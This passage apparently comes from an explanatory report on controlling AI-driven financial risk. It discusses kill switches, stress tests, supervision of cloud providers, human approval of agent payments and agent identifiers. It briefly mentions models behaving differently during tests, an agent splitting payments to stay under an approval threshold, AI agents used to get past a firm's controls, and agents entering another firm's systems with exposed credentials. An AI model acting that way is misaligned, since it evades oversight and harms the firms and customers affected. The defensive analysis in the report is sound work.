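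A switch triggered by a fall in prices would be the simplest, because nobody would have to find out whether AI caused the fall. But it would be an ordinary circuit breaker, and existing ones already cover sharp falls in share prices. It could also miss a model that leads every bank to misjudge the same borrower, which could do great damage without any sudden fall in prices. A switch triggered by a faulty model would be more selective, but someone would have to recognise the fault within minutes and know which orders came from the model.

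No institution is clearly suited to decide when to halt trading. An exchange sees orders but may not know which model produced them. The model's developer may see a surge in requests but doesn't know its customers' investments. A supervisor could demand both kinds of information, but regulators needed three months to assemble the trading records of the 2010 flash crash. It would probably work best for the exchange to halt trading immediately under a fixed rule and for the supervisor to decide whether it can resume.

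The switch could also remove buyers along with sellers. Suppose investors want to sell 1,000 shares and buy 600, and AI agents account for 700 of the shares offered and 500 of the shares sought. Without the agents, 300 shares are for sale and only 100 have buyers. The gap halves from 400 shares to 200, but the proportion of shares for sale that have buyers falls from 60% to a third. Halting all trading would avoid this imbalance, but it would also stop pension funds and companies that need to trade for ordinary reasons.

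Stopping agents may also leave transactions half finished. If an agent stopped after buying shares but before selling futures to offset the risk, its owner would be exposed. A regulator could let agents finish such trades while forbidding new ones, and could keep payments and settlement running. Switching off the model everywhere would be much riskier, because hospitals or payment systems may use it too. If they do, the shutdown would cause the common-mode failure that the regulator wanted to avoid.

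A market-wide switch would also be an attractive target. Someone who could operate it, or feed false data into its trigger, could shut down a market without attacking any bank. Perrow saw this kind of danger in safety devices, which add parts that can fail.

### Stress tests that leave out the cause

A stress test checks whether a firm could survive a hypothetical emergency. It can help firms prepare for unforeseen failures if the scenario specifies what stops working without specifying why. A bank that can manage for three days without its AI provider can do so whether the cause is a bankruptcy, a cyberattack or a faulty update.

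Testing firms separately can miss what happens when they all respond at once. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash in an emergency by selling 20 units of bonds, and the market can absorb 60 before prices fall sharply. Each plan looks sound on its own, but together the funds would try to sell 200. In a test with several rounds, the organisers tell each fund what the others did between rounds, so it can revise its plan. The Bank of England has already run such an exercise, and Breeden argued that AI makes this work more important.

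She also urged authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before. In April 2026, the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was running scenarios and simulations to see whether herding by AI could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank was responding to the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

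A tester can learn from the firms' answers how many would fail and how many have a working alternative, which surveys of suppliers don't reveal. But the results can soon be outdated, because a developer may update its model the following week. Breeden also noted evidence that some models behave differently during tests.

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published in June, describes a more specific scenario that a British industry group now includes in its scenario library. In it, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a financial firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit fraud on a large scale. A scenario like this tests the firm's defences against a known threat, but it may reveal little about how the firm would cope with an unfamiliar one.

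### Supervising the companies that many firms rely on

A bank can switch providers, but it usually can't make a large cloud company change its practices. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives EU financial supervisors some power over such companies. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 critical technology providers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

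The supervisors can inspect these providers, demand information and recommend changes. They can fine a provider that withholds information, but they can't directly force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the provider. That threat is hard to carry out when few alternatives exist, and an order to stop quickly could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

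A 2023 UK law allows the Treasury to name critical providers, which must then meet resilience standards and report serious incidents. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the Treasury Committee complained that the government had still not named any company.

Financial firms can do some of the oversight of their providers themselves. The FSB recommends contracts that give them rights to information, audits and an orderly exit. Several firms can audit a provider together, which costs each of them less and may reveal how many depend on the same system. The FSB also notes that developers seldom explain in their published documents how a financial firm can integrate their models safely. Supervision and audits mainly make a provider more likely to prevent a fault or recover from one quickly, and do not reduce the number of firms that rely on it.

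### Human approval for AI agents

The FSB draft also proposes safeguards for firms that use AI agents. Firms could give each agent an identifier, keep a record of its transactions and require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value. They could prevent an agent from using payment systems directly and test how it interacts with other agents before and after deploying it. A kill switch could shut the agent down completely or gradually return its work to people. A gradual handover may suit important services better because customers don't lose the whole service at once.

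The staff time needed for approvals depends on how often people have to give them. If a bank's agents make 10,000 payments a day, 2% exceed the threshold and each check takes three minutes, staff spend ten hours a day on checks. If the share rises to 20% in a panic, the checks take 100 hours. The queue would slow the outflow of money, which helps in a run, but also delay payments that customers urgently need. Tired staff might start to approve everything. The FSB therefore advises firms to investigate when people consistently accept an agent's recommendations without changing them.

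Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action. Requiring approval only for payments above a threshold reduces the work, but an agent could stay below it by splitting a large payment into small ones. A second limit, on the total per hour, would prevent this within one firm, but it would not prevent a run by many customers. If 10,000 customers' agents each withdraw $5,000, a bank loses $50 million without any payment reaching a threshold of $10,000. To slow such a run, the bank would also need a limit on total withdrawals, and announcing one might frighten depositors.

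The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical for riskier uses and advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. It replaced the draft's suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees" with a statement that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change matters because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee might expect it to question an absurd instruction, as an experienced one would.

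An agent's abilities can also change when it gets new tools, according to the final report as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A threshold that is safe while an agent only drafts payments may therefore be unsafe once it can send them. According to the same report, avoiding AI also has risks, including a weaker ability to detect cyberattacks.

### Identifying agents and undoing their actions

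*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues, proposes shared technical systems outside the agents to help others deal with a firm's agents, which the firm's own controls don't do. An agent would present an identifier that others could use to find out who is responsible for it and what tests it has passed. Activity records, which Chan and colleagues had proposed in an earlier paper, would show what the agent did. Rollbacks would let people cancel or reverse its actions, as banks do with some fraudulent payments.

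In the infant-formula case, the manufacturer could use identifiers to see that the same model was behind all four wholesalers' orders, and then treat the orders as one sign of a shortage instead of four. Records would show that each agent had reacted to the rising price. The whole run of orders took only an hour, so the manufacturer could cancel all of them if it also waited two hours before confirming large orders.

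Orders become harder to cancel as the goods pass to other buyers. If a wholesaler has already promised its stock to a hospital, reversing the wholesaler's own order forces it to break that promise, so a late reversal can start another cascade. A firm that expects to be able to reverse its mistakes may also take less care to avoid them. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be reversed at all.

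Identifiers work best when an agent's owner wants others to recognise it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems with exposed credentials and had no reason to identify themselves as OpenAI's. A website could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent might then pretend to be a person. Detailed records could also reveal a company's plans to its competitors, so somebody would have to control who can read them.

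Parts of the shared infrastructure that Chan and colleagues propose already exist, but the full system is not in general use. Card networks and banks have long been able to reverse some payments, and companies are building ways for agents to prove that they have permission to buy. In September 2025 Google announced a payment protocol in which customers digitally sign a record of what an agent may buy. But no identifier works everywhere. Breeden is concerned that AI firms and payment companies will each create a separate system, and that agents on different systems will be unable to deal with one another. Barr reported that banks had found agents in customers' accounts and could not confirm that they were authorised, which suggests that adoption is still patchy.

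### Fallbacks that need no computer

Backups that use no digital system depend least on AI. In *When digital systems fail*, the ITU, the UN's disaster-risk office and Sciences Po recommend that countries work together on such backups and plan jointly for failures that cross sectors. They also recommend updating risk rules to cover unintentional disruptions and mapping how sectors depend on one another. Compare the Cloud's *Solar storms to submarine cables* lists preserving non-digital skills as a priority.

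Onmanorama (2026), citing the same publication, reports that many organisations have let those skills disappear or no longer test them, and that manual methods often can't replace a large system. Suppose a wholesaler's agents normally handle 1,000 orders a day and its remaining staff can handle 100 by telephone. The staff can keep hospitals and the most vulnerable infants supplied only if someone has decided beforehand which orders come first and printed the list.

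A manual fallback can be very useful when computers fail. In March 2019, a cyberattack disabled the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, but the company kept many operations going by hand. A few days later, its division for shaped aluminium products was still running at only about half its usual capacity. Norsk Hydro still had workers who knew the processes, but keeping people in practice costs money every year.

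Firms can also back one another up. Breeden asked whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions, and cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022 as an example. She also suggested completely separate backup systems for the most important firms, or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from empty machines. Separate backups would be expensive, and they would help little if the main and backup systems contained the same faulty model. Shared arrangements cost less but create new links between firms through which a fault could spread.

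### What a firm, a state and a group of states can do

A firm benefits from limiting what its agents are allowed to do, keeping a manual fallback and introducing updates gradually, even if its competitors do nothing. Measures that mainly protect others need wider adoption. Suppose each firm has eight dependents, and a dependent without a breaking point has a 25% chance of failing when that firm fails. Each failure then causes two more on average. If 40% of firms install breaking points that fully protect them, each failure still causes 1.2 more, and a cascade can keep growing. At 60%, each failure causes 0.8 more, and the expected total is five failures, including the first. Early adopters help make the whole system safer, but the largest improvement comes when adoption passes one-half.

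A state can make protection compulsory, halt trading on its exchanges and require fallbacks for essential services, but it may choose to rely on its existing rules. On 19 October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good practice for AI but proposed no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The regulator had found that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would respond when something went wrong, and its approach depends on those firms improving.

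National measures are weaker when the developer or the customers are abroad. If one country halts trading in a company's shares, orders may move to another country where the same shares trade. The EU can supervise critical providers for all its members, but most international arrangements are voluntary. The FSB (2026) stressed that its draft practices were not an international standard and that it had not written them for the recent risks from the most advanced models. In June 2026 the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks further and asked cyber experts to share more information. They did not agree on a common trigger for halting AI agents or on who would have authority to restart them.
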